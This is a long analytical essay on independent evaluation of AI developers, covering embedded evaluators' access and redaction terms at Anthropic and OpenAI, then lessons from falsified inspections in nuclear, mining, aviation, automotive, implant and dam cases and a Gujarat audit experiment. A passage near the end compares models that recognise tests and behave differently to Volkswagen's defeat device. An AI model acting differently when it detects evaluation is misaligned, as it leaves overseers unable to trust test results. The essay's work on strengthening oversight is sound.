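Some rule of this kind is reasonable. Employees misremember or repeat rumours, and a careful investigator would look for a document before publishing what one person told her. If an engineer said that a March test had taken place in May, Apollo could look for a time stamp in the logs. If it found one, it would not need OpenAI's attestation, though OpenAI could still ask it to redact the evidence.

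The rule is much harder to satisfy when the allegation is that a test was never run. If the engineer said this about OpenAI's March test, there would be no log to find. Apollo would have to show that it had searched everywhere a log could be, which it could hardly do with access to only some models and periods. Its only practical way to publish the allegation might then be to get an attestation from OpenAI. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal, but it isn't clear how much it could say about what OpenAI had refused to attest to.

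OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding makes the company look bad. That rule may be difficult to enforce, because an embarrassing finding can easily also be a trade secret. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

### The terms side by side

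The table compares four arrangements whose terms have become at least partly public.

| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator? | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | METR's donors; METR takes no fee | Not reported | Not reported | METR's donors; METR takes no fee |
| What can it see? | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, except customer data, legal advice and normally architecture | Material for a narrow review | Material on four agreed claims, for specific models and periods; staff whom OpenAI approves | Checkpoints, test records and monitoring records from one training run |
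| Who may block or redact? | Anthropic may redact in defined categories but cannot veto | Anthropic must approve publication | OpenAI may request redactions, and must attest to staff statements that Apollo cannot prove | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| What may it say about its limits? | It may describe its access and dispute redactions | Not reported | It may explain the effect of redactions and report a refused attestation | Under OpenAI's usual practice, it may say whether there were major redactions |

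METR has much wider access at Anthropic than at OpenAI, so readers can tell little from an evaluator's name about how thorough a review could be. But OpenAI is more open in some cases. Apollo may publish conclusions that OpenAI dislikes, whereas SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish anything from its review.

### Has either company kept its September promise?

Anthropic has kept Amodei's promise for METR, at least on paper, but has not yet extended the same right to SecureBio. In September it announced that Faculty would be its first embedded evaluator, without settling the details of access and reporting.

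Apollo's terms partly reflect OpenAI's promise of editorial independence. Apollo writes its own conclusions and can tell readers about some of the restrictions. But when employees' statements are the only evidence for a finding, OpenAI's power to refuse an attestation gives it considerable control over whether the finding appears.

The promise of employee-like access looks further from being met. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages would be especially useful for checking a schedule, because staff who miss a deadline are likely to mention it to each other at the time. OpenAI's announcement listed discussions with researchers among the resources assessors could receive, but only as each evaluation requires.

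OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to the announcement that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. METR had said that independent investigators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones also reported that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team.

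OpenAI replied that this is a first phase. It told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that they have a process for obtaining statements about things they learn informally.

When METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August, their two researchers were escorted and worked on OpenAI devices that could not leave the building. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The researchers could not independently disclose redactions. Apollo has the right to explain the effect of redactions, which is a clear improvement.

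Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and the choice of assessors, but he judged that they did not meet Altman's commitment. He noticed that OpenAI had presented them as fulfilling its obligations under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement from September, without mentioning Altman's promise. His judgement that they fell short seems right, because employees do not usually need the company's permission before a serious conversation with a colleague, although "employee-like" is a vague term and plenty of employees cannot see every project. OpenAI could make its phased approach more credible by naming a date for the next phase and the access it will add.

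### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

OpenAI's list of approved employees attracted more suspicion because a few weeks earlier, on 1 October, the company had confirmed that it had dismissed three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. In its first statement, quoted in Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

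Korbak and Balesni linked their dismissals to their contacts with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. He wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that he believed the real reason was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

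Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang wrote that the dismissals would teach remaining staff not to raise concerns or work closely with outside groups. In a joint letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with independent researchers and preserve its ability to monitor its models.

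OpenAI rejected their account on 9 October. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They agreed with the letter that monitoring is important and said contracts with outside assessors were nearly complete.

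OpenAI dismissed the three and gave the handling of sensitive information as its reason. The dispute is over whether they broke the rules and whether that was the real reason. OpenAI and the researchers may be describing some of the same conversations, since Korbak could see a discussion with METR as part of his job while the company sees it as a breach of policy. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the rule. OpenAI has said it generally keeps employment matters private.

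Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, but METR got less than it had asked for. Korbak was unimpressed. He called Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI wanted to walk it back quietly.

Even if OpenAI was right about all three, its other employees may now be more cautious with evaluators. A list of approved staff could help a little, because people on it would know they had permission to talk, but they would also know that OpenAI could easily work out who had talked. Clear written rules on what staff may share, and a promise not to punish honest mistakes made within those rules, would protect them better. OpenAI's leaders said they would be "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith, but an employee deciding whether to mention a missed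 test would probably want something more precise.

### Who funds the evaluators?

Anthropic says an evaluator should hold no stake in the company it examines and not depend on that company for money or operations. METR, which takes no payment from AI companies, comes close to meeting this standard. It said in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in the previous six months. It lists charitable foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

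With $71 million, METR could probably pay for some of the model use that developers give it free, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model. In an undated forum post, *elizabethbarnes s quick takes*, METR's founder acknowledged that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At that time, METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits. It now refuses any donation made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

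Faculty's position is more complicated because its owner, Accenture, has a good deal to lose if its relationship with Anthropic goes badly. Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Faculty's staff may still do honest work, but Faculty would probably need strong separation from Accenture to meet Anthropic's own condition of financial independence.

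Press reports on OpenAI's November agreements don't say whether Apollo, Goodfire or Transluce will receive a fee. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it still has a financial interest in OpenAI's good opinion because OpenAI may make another offer. Readers of Goodfire's findings should know about that interest.

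Donor funding doesn't solve the selection problem either. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR's account of how it wrote its four-company report suggests that even a well-funded charity feels this pressure.

### Are six people enough?

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs as saying, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and predicted that METR's staff would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell's company does security testing, so he may stand to gain from larger audits, but the arithmetic supports him. Six evaluators each reading 200 transcripts every working day for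 four months would get through about 100,000, whereas Anthropic's widened search for unauthorised access covered about 481 million.

The evaluators will therefore need AI systems to do much of the reading. METR and Redwood relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the Hugging Face attack, but Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

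Time on site was also a problem in that investigation. OpenAI at first gave the researchers two days, which grew to six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the final visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Evaluators who stay for four months are much more likely to notice that something is missing and to have time to wait while the company finds it.

Six people are too few to examine everything a developer does, but checking whether it ran its scheduled tests on time is a much smaller task. If a developer had promised 40 tests in a year, two people could probably check them all in a few weeks, so six are enough if somebody assigns them to do it.

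### Working for one developer at a time

Developers fear that evaluators will carry their secrets to rivals. People familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that the companies had discussed having employees observe embedded teams as they worked, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. A constant observer would protect secrets, but would also make it very hard for other employees to speak frankly to the evaluators.

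METR keeps its embedded team at Anthropic separate from its other staff. The team members work under confidentiality agreements, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This lets METR assess several developers without giving every researcher access to all their secrets, but people who understand one company's weaknesses may be unable to warn colleagues to look for them at another.

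The companies' concern is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models earlier in the year and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believed they had reached no sensitive information. Good security requires money and staff time, which small evaluators may struggle to find.

Rules against working for two companies would also quickly use up the small pool of experts. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord hosted a separate team of six, they would need 36 people with the right skills. Some of the most likely candidates already work for the developers.

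Evaluators may also go on to work for the developers they examine. An evaluator who hopes for such a job has a reason to be lenient, and a developer could weaken a troublesome team by hiring its best members. None of the publicly reported terms includes a waiting period before an evaluator can join the company. A waiting period would reduce the temptation, though it might also discourage good researchers from becoming evaluators.

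### The first reports

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report soon after the embedded arrangement became public, but it isn't clear that either was done under that arrangement. Anthropic still had a veto over the first, published on 20 October, so that review seems to have been done under older terms. The November review seems more likely to have been done under the new arrangement, because METR had wider access. But METR began work on it before the announcement and doesn't name the embedded team as its author in its list of publications.

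METR has said its report from the embedded work will describe its scope, access and other limitations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. By the end of November, none of OpenAI's four assessors appears to have published anything under that month's agreements. Apollo did not say when its four months would start, but they would end in mid-March 2027 if they began on the day of the announcement. It has promised to report the questions it could not assess and is free to report any attestation that OpenAI declined to give.

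## How did inspection records in other industries come to be false?

Official inquiries have explained how safety records in several older industries came to be false, in far more detail than anyone has examined an AI developer's test logs. In six of the best-known cases, staff usually left the bad findings out of the record of a real inspection, or an honest inspector examined something that differed from what went into use. Companies rarely invented a whole inspection.

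Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has worked elsewhere. The six cases partly support this argument, but in every one somebody outside the company was also supposed to be checking, so they are just as much a warning about outside inspection.

### The cracks missing from Tokyo Electric's reports

In August 2002 Japan's nuclear regulator announced that it had found falsified records of cracks at three nuclear plants owned by Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the country's largest utility. The Japan Times (2002) reported that TEPCO had submitted a list of 29 suspect records covering 13 reactors. According to TEPCO's *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified (16 cases)*, the company confirmed improper conduct in 16 of the 29 cases and found none in the rest.

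The inspections were genuine. Most of the confirmed cases concerned cracks found in the core shroud, a steel cylinder around the reactor's fuel. Often the English version of the report mentioned cracks that the Japanese version left out. At one Fukushima reactor, inspections found cracks in 1993, 1995 and 1996, and the Japanese report for each year omitted them.

TEPCO also falsified dates. It told the ministry that it had found certain cracks in November 1996 when it had found them in September, so an inspector who compared the discovery date in the file with the date of the report would not have noticed the two-month delay. In other cases, staff painted four clamps black to hide a repair and used a metal plate to cover cracks in a shroud that ministry inspectors were coming to see.

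The ministry could have caught this in 1998, when it received an anonymous tip about cracks at another Fukushima reactor and sent inspectors. TEPCO deleted mention of the cracks from its report. Before the ministry checked its records, TEPCO also asked for the cracks to be removed from the English version so that the two would match. Comparing two copies of a record is a good way to find omissions only if the company can't edit both before the inspector arrives.

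The case that became public began with a whistleblower, an American employee of General Electric (GE), which had carried out inspections for TEPCO. Modern Power Systems dates the whistleblower's report to mid-2000, two years before the regulator's announcement. Nuclear Engineering International mentions claims that the ministry had colluded in hiding the problem during those years. Some sources in a later Modern Power Systems article say instead that the regulator could not confirm the allegations because TEPCO had destroyed inspection records and repaired the equipment. Both accounts could be partly true. Either way, confirming the tip required evidence that TEPCO had not already removed.

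TEPCO's internal inquiry concluded that maintenance staff had come to believe they need not report a problem as long as it didn't affect safety. That may have been easier to believe because many of the inspections were voluntary, agreed between operators and the regulator. In this respect TEPCO is the closest of the six to an AI developer that sets its own testing schedule. But TEPCO also falsified technical data to get through compulsory government inspections, and in 2007 it admitted to having done so nearly 200 times between 1977 and 2002, Dawn reported. The 2002 inquiry had therefore found only part of the problem.

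### Two sets of books at Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia. The law required the operator, a subsidiary of Massey Energy, to examine the mine every week and before and during each shift, and to list every hazard in a book that miners and federal inspectors could read. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration found that the company also kept internal production and maintenance books, which listed hazards missing from the official one. Some of these hazards existed on the day of the explosion. For example, water sprays had been removed from the coal-cutting machine.

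Safety+Health's *MSHA: UBB had two sets of books* describes a briefing about the Upper Big Branch (UBB) mine by Kevin Stricklin, the coal administrator at the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). Stricklin said that keeping a second book was legal, but leaving hazards out of the official book was not. He gave three dates on which the two books disagreed.

Examiners at Upper Big Branch invented some entries. According to an MSHA presentation, they left gas detectors switched off for long periods, skipped air measurements, and recorded false readings anyway. In the weeks before the explosion, nobody tested for methane in the area where it began.

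Federal inspectors who visited the mine seldom saw it in its normal state. Staff on the surface warned those underground when an inspector arrived, which gave crews time to fix or hide hazards. The company also changed the ventilation along the inspectors' planned route. An inspector could therefore write an honest report about conditions that lasted only as long as his visit. A federal court later convicted the mine's former head of security of lying to investigators about these warnings.

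For about four years before the explosion, MSHA received no safety complaints about underground conditions, although both the agency and the company ran complaint hotlines. Miners testified that they feared losing their jobs if they complained. An outsider could easily have taken the lack of complaints as a good sign, and might do the same if an AI developer reported a year without complaints from staff.

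MSHA had a reason to stress the company's deceit, because its own inspectors had failed to prevent the disaster. Government Executive's *Mine safety agency offers self-criticism in probe of 2010 disaster* (2011) notes that the inquiry brought new criticism of both the agency and Massey. But the main findings don't depend on MSHA's account of itself, because investigators had both sets of books, interviewed 269 people and reviewed about 88,000 pages of documents. An audit after the explosion also found that the mine had twice as many accidents in 2009 as the company had reported.

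### Missing paperwork at Boeing

A door plug is a panel that fills an opening in an aircraft's side where some airlines would have an emergency exit. On 5 January 2024, one came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed, and eight people suffered minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) that the four bolts meant to hold the plug down were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

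Workers had opened the plug on 18 September 2023 to give a contractor access to damaged rivets. Boeing's rules required them to create a removal record, which would have prompted an inspection after the plug was closed again, but nobody created one. The next evening an employee sent colleagues a photograph showing the plug closed, with no bolts in the three visible positions. On 20 September, when wall panels already covered the plug, a quality inspector signed off the completed work. She told investigators that she did this by checking that all the earlier steps had signatures, without looking at the aircraft.

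Every statement and signature in this file may have been honest, but the final signature still gave the impression that somebody had inspected work that nobody had inspected. The NTSB never established who opened or closed the plug. It reconstructed the dates largely from badge logs, text messages and the photograph, which people had created for other purposes and had no reason to falsify.

The NTSB found 62 documented occasions since 2018 on which workers at Boeing had opened or removed a door plug, and every one had the required paperwork. An auditor reading those records would have found perfect compliance and missed any opening that nobody documented. An AI auditor faces the same problem with a developer's test logs, which may be incomplete.

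The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing's procedure for removing parts had documented problems going back at least ten years. It also found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which was supposed to oversee Boeing, had accepted corrective actions that didn't work.

The FAA also authorises some Boeing employees to certify aircraft on its behalf. Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026) describes how another Boeing employee pressed one of them to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The inspector had already correctly decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The FAA fined Boeing $3.1 million, the legal maximum, for this and other violations, including hundreds of breaches of quality rules. Senator Richard Blumenthal complained that Boeing could easily absorb the fine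 as a cost of doing business.

In a separate case involving the larger 787, Boeing told staff in April 2024 that a worker in South Carolina had noticed an irregularity in a required test where the wings join the body, and had told his manager. According to Claims Journal (2024), Boeing found that several people had not been performing the test. Fortune (2024) reported that the FAA opened an investigation after Boeing disclosed falsified inspection records, and that Boeing's engineers saw no immediate danger to flights. The FAA does not appear to have announced an outcome, so most of what is public comes from Boeing. How the problem came to light is still encouraging, because the worker spoke up, his manager passed the report on and Boeing told the FAA, all without an accident.

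In 2026 the FAA dealt with another gap in 787 inspections. It proposed a rule on fuel-tank sealant that had not been inspected as required during production (Federal Register, 2026). The final order takes effect on 7 December and covers 60 American aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records*). No public information connects the order with the 2024 investigation. Each aircraft needs about 34 hours of work, at a cost of $2,890. This is a fairly cheap way to make up for a missing record, but it is possible only because the sealant can still be inspected.

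### The car that behaved well in the laboratory

Volkswagen's American emissions results accurately showed that its diesel cars met the limits in the laboratory. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that software in the cars detected when they were being tested for emissions and turned the full pollution controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, put the number of affected vehicles at nearly half a million.

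The software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. These inputs closely matched the official test procedure, so Volkswagen's engineers knew which readings would indicate a test. They had started work on the engine in about 2006 and soon realised that it couldn't both satisfy customers and meet stricter American emissions limits.

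The EPA and California's regulators would have learned nothing from repeating the standard test, because Volkswagen's cars could detect the laboratory and would have passed each time. Researchers at West Virginia University got different results by also measuring emissions on the road. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* recounts that the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had commissioned them to test three European diesels. Their puzzling results led to questions and, in September 2015, to a formal notice of violation.

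The researchers needed cars and measuring equipment, but no access to Volkswagen's records, so their results did not depend on files the company could destroy. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to obstructing justice by destroying documents, as well as to conspiracy and making false statements to customs, according to the US Department of Justice.

### What TÜV Rheinland saw at the implant factory

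European rules required the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) to have a private certifier approve its quality system before it could sell breast implants. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. PIP's paperwork described implants filled with an approved medical gel, but the company filled most of them with a cheaper gel of its own, made with industrial silicone.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. Staff hid the unauthorised materials before the inspectors came. The inspectors did not examine the company's purchasing records or test any implants, and what they saw during the visits matched the paperwork.

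Simple arithmetic on the purchasing records could have exposed the substitution. To use invented figures, suppose a factory buys 3,000 kilograms of approved gel in a year and each implant needs 300 grams. That is enough for 10,000 implants, so if the factory sold 50,000, at least 40,000 contained something else. An auditor makes a similar check when she compares the computing an AI developer declared for its tests with the amount its machines recorded.

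French regulators discovered PIP's fraud in March 2010, when they inspected the factory after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that certifiers such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, though they had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply. French appeal courts nonetheless found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The company has always maintained that PIP deceived it too.

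TÜV Rheinland had certified a system for making the implants, but a patient who saw the certificate would probably have assumed that somebody had examined the implants themselves.

### Who would sign for the dam at Brumadinho?

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing company separate from TÜV Rheinland, had declared the dam stable in June and September 2018. The dam's owner, the mining company Vale, was paying TÜV SÜD for its work and needed the declaration to keep the mine running.

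Engineers judge such a dam partly by its factor of safety:

$$F = \frac{\text{strength of the material}}{\text{stress acting on it}}$$

A dam with a factor of safety of 1 is on the point of failing. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated about 1.09 for the type of failure that worried them most, while specialists had recommended at least 1.3. TÜV SÜD did not conceal the calculation from Vale, but its engineers still signed the declaration that the dam was stable.

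Emails that investigators obtained after the collapse suggest why. In May 2018 one of the engineers told colleagues that the dam seemed likely to fall short, that strictly speaking they could not sign if it did, and that he expected Vale to press them to sign anyway. Prosecutors also alleged that Vale had stopped using another consultancy that would not certify the dam. In January 2020 they charged 16 people from the two companies with homicide.

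The charges are unproven, and TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility, saying its declarations complied with Brazilian standards. But whatever the courts decide, the emails are strong evidence that an engineer felt commercial pressure before he signed. More access would not have helped him much, because he already had the worrying number. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms for AI auditors to stop developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor, as Vale did if the prosecutors are right about the other consultancy.

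### Sorting the six cases

Between them, the six cases involve a failure of every one of the five checks.

| Case | Who was meant to check | Check that failed | How the record came to mislead | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Electric | The ministry's inspectors | When; with what result | Staff altered or omitted entries | A whistleblower |
| Upper Big Branch | Company examiners; MSHA | Whether tests took place; with what result | Staff invented readings and prepared the mine for inspectors | An accident, then the company's books and witnesses |
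| 737 MAX 9 door plug | Boeing's quality inspectors; the FAA | Whether an inspection took place | Nobody created the record | An accident |
| Volkswagen | The EPA and California's regulators | Whether the conclusion followed | Engineers built the car to pass the test | Independent measurement |
| PIP implants | TÜV Rheinland | Which version | Inspectors saw only what the company showed them | Surgeons' reports, then a regulator's inspection |
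| Brumadinho dam | TÜV SÜD | Whether the conclusion followed | The certifier signed under commercial pressure | An accident, then emails that investigators obtained |

Inventing a record is risky because another record may contradict it. For example, a gas detector's memory might show that it was off when an examiner wrote down a reading. A missing record is safer for whoever is responsible, since there is nothing to contradict, and an auditor will notice the gap only if she knows from another source that the work happened.

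An inspector's report can be truthful even when the company has prepared for the inspection or controlled what the inspector sees. A company that prepares changes the thing being inspected, as Upper Big Branch did with its ventilation, while one that controls what the inspector sees hides it, as PIP did by moving the industrial silicone elsewhere. Commercial pressure comes later, when the inspector has the facts and must decide what to write.

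Accidents exposed three of the six cases. Seized documents explained a good deal afterwards, but they did not first reveal the problem in any of them. Investigators had a reason to demand the documents only because people had died or a panel had fallen off an aircraft.

### How far can anyone argue from scandals?

Six famous failures can't be used to estimate how often inspection records are false. People remember them because they were dramatic, and accurate records don't prompt official inquiries. The few numbers in the sources that look like failure rates don't help much.

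TEPCO confirmed misconduct in 16 of 29 cases, or 55%, but all 29 were already under suspicion, so that rate is almost no guide to how many of its other records were false. At Boeing, if the Alaska Airlines aircraft was the only one whose plug workers opened without a record, they skipped the record in 1 of 63 openings, or about 1.6%. But investigators discovered that case only because the plug fell off. If workers had opened ten other plugs without a record and replaced the bolts properly, probably nobody would know, and the true rate would be 11 in 73, or 15%.

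Scandals make false records look more harmful than they usually are, because harmless ones attract no attention. They may also make false records look rarer than they are, as TEPCO's later admission of nearly 200 falsifications suggests. Estimating a rate would require rechecking a random sample of inspections, which a few researchers have done in controlled studies. The six cases can show only that certain kinds of deception are possible and how people carried them out.

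It is also true that some industries with bad scandals are very safe. Commercial flying is the obvious example. One reason is that a false record usually has to coincide with other failures before anyone gets hurt. Suppose one record in 100 is false, one false record in 100 hides a dangerous defect, and later checks miss one such defect in ten. The chance that a given record leads to an undetected danger is then

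$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.00001$$

or one in 100,000. With enough layers of protection, an industry can tolerate quite a lot of bad paperwork.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. At Upper Big Branch, managers who put production first weakened the examinations, ventilation, maintenance and complaints system together. Aviation does better partly because its investigators have legal powers and publish their findings, and because regulators can act on a whole fleet, as the FAA did when it grounded 171 aircraft for checks after the door plug came off.

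This objection is a good reason not to treat every false record as proof of danger. The 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi, for example, followed an earthquake and tsunami, and TEPCO had replaced several of the cracked shrouds years before. The objection is a weaker reason to relax about AI. The industry has had little time to build other layers of protection, and a developer may rely heavily on its safety tests when it decides whether to release a model, which would make a false record more damaging.

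### Does the comparison with AI testing hold?

The organisational parts of these cases apply fairly well to AI companies. TEPCO's English and Japanese reports resemble an AI developer's internal memo and public system card, respectively, and a reviewer who sees only the system card is like someone who could read only the Japanese report. Boeing's quality inspector, who checked signatures without looking at the aircraft, resembles an executive who approves a release after reading that every team has signed off. Both the inspector and the executive could be honest and still not notice that a test was missing.

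A substitution like PIP's could plausibly happen in AI, because outsiders generally can't confirm that the model in service is the one the developer tested. Models that recognise a test resemble Volkswagen's cars, but Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to do this, whereas a model may learn to do it in training without anyone intending it. A developer could therefore publish misleading results in good faith, and a search of its emails would find no evidence of fraud.

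The commercial pressure is also similar, except that Vale could stop paying TÜV SÜD, while an AI developer can pressure an unpaid evaluator such as METR mainly by withholding access to the developer's next model.

AI developers are in some ways easier to check. Explosions, collapses and ordinary wear destroy physical evidence, but a developer can store an exact copy of a model for years. If the record of a March test is missing, an auditor could rerun the test on the March checkpoint, much as airlines will now inspect the sealant on their 787s. The auditor would also need the original settings and tools, and the result couldn't show what the developer knew when it released the model.

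Anyone can independently test a public chatbot, just as the researchers in West Virginia could test a Volkswagen on the road. But outsiders can't test models that only a developer's own staff use, and some of the most serious risks may come from those models.

AI failures may also be harder to trace. When a mine explodes, investigators know which site to examine and whose records to read. If somebody used a chatbot to help plan an attack, the police might never find out, and even if they did, they would have little reason to ask whether the developer had skipped a test six months earlier. Accidents revealed the false records in three of these six cases. If the AI industry relied on accidents to reveal its false records, they could go undetected for a long time.

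No inquiry appears to have found that a leading AI developer invented a safety test. This is only mildly reassuring, because an outsider with only TEPCO's published reports could have said the same about TEPCO in 1997.

These cases differ most from AI evaluations in who sets the standard. Volkswagen had to meet a legal limit, PIP had to use an approved gel, and Massey had to check for methane. They cheated because an honest result would have been a failure and they could not change the standard. AI developers often write their own tests, decide how much effort to put into them, and choose the score that would count as dangerous. A developer that wanted a reassuring result could get one by running an easy test honestly, on the promised date, and recording the result accurately. It would have much less reason to falsify its records, so an auditor who found them in order would only have ruled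 out a kind of cheating that the developer had little need for.

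## Which changes to inspection make reports more truthful?

In the Indian state of Gujarat, inspectors reported pollution far more truthfully after factories stopped choosing and paying them and after other people began rechecking their readings. This finding comes from a randomised experiment, which is much stronger evidence than any scandal. The evidence for most other remedies, including surprise visits and better scheduling, is weaker.

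### How Gujarat's factories bought their audits

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that are likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the usual system, the factory chose and paid the auditor.

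The court that created the system also included safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 factories a year. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed inaccurate reports.

These safeguards did not work well. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors probably weren't taking all the readings they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Factory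 owners went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator did nothing with them.

### What the experiment changed

The researchers worked with the regulator and studied all 473 eligible factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 to a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor it had to use. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges also back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings to test whether the auditors had reported truthfully. The college staff arrived unannounced and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Half of these visits took place within ten days of the audit.

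In the second year, the researchers linked auditors' pay to their accuracy. For each pollutant $p$ they calculated

$$\Delta_p = \frac{\text{auditor's reading} - \text{back-check reading}}{\text{standard deviation of back-check readings}}$$

A score of zero meant the two readings matched, and a negative score meant the auditor reported less pollution than the back-checker found. The researchers combined each auditor's scores into one measure. They paid the most accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

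Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at some factories still under the old system, which let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent readings under both systems. They did not pass these results to the regulator or use them to set anyone's pay.

### Most of the false passes disappeared

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot from their boilers, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. This suggests that auditors were inventing figures that would pass without being suspiciously low.

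Across all pollutants, the back-checkers found about 56% of readings within the limits, while auditors reported almost 85%. The new system cut this 29-percentage-point gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some dishonesty remained, as auditors' particulate readings were still much more likely than the back-checks to be just below the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms involved in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' reports under the two systems and found that it reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms. The same firm would report a violation at one factory and hide a similar one at another, depending on who had hired it and whether anyone might check its work.

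Factories under both systems knew when their audits would happen, but the back-checks were a surprise. Some of the 29-point gap could therefore have come from factories running their pollution controls properly on audit days, rather than from auditors lying. This can't easily explain the improvement under the new system, because factories there had the same notice of audits and more reason to prepare.

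### Pollution fell at the dirtiest factories

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories under both systems. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution hardly changed.

This average depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They thought the high readings were genuine because those factories had long records of violations. Still, the size of the reduction is less certain than the improvement in reporting.

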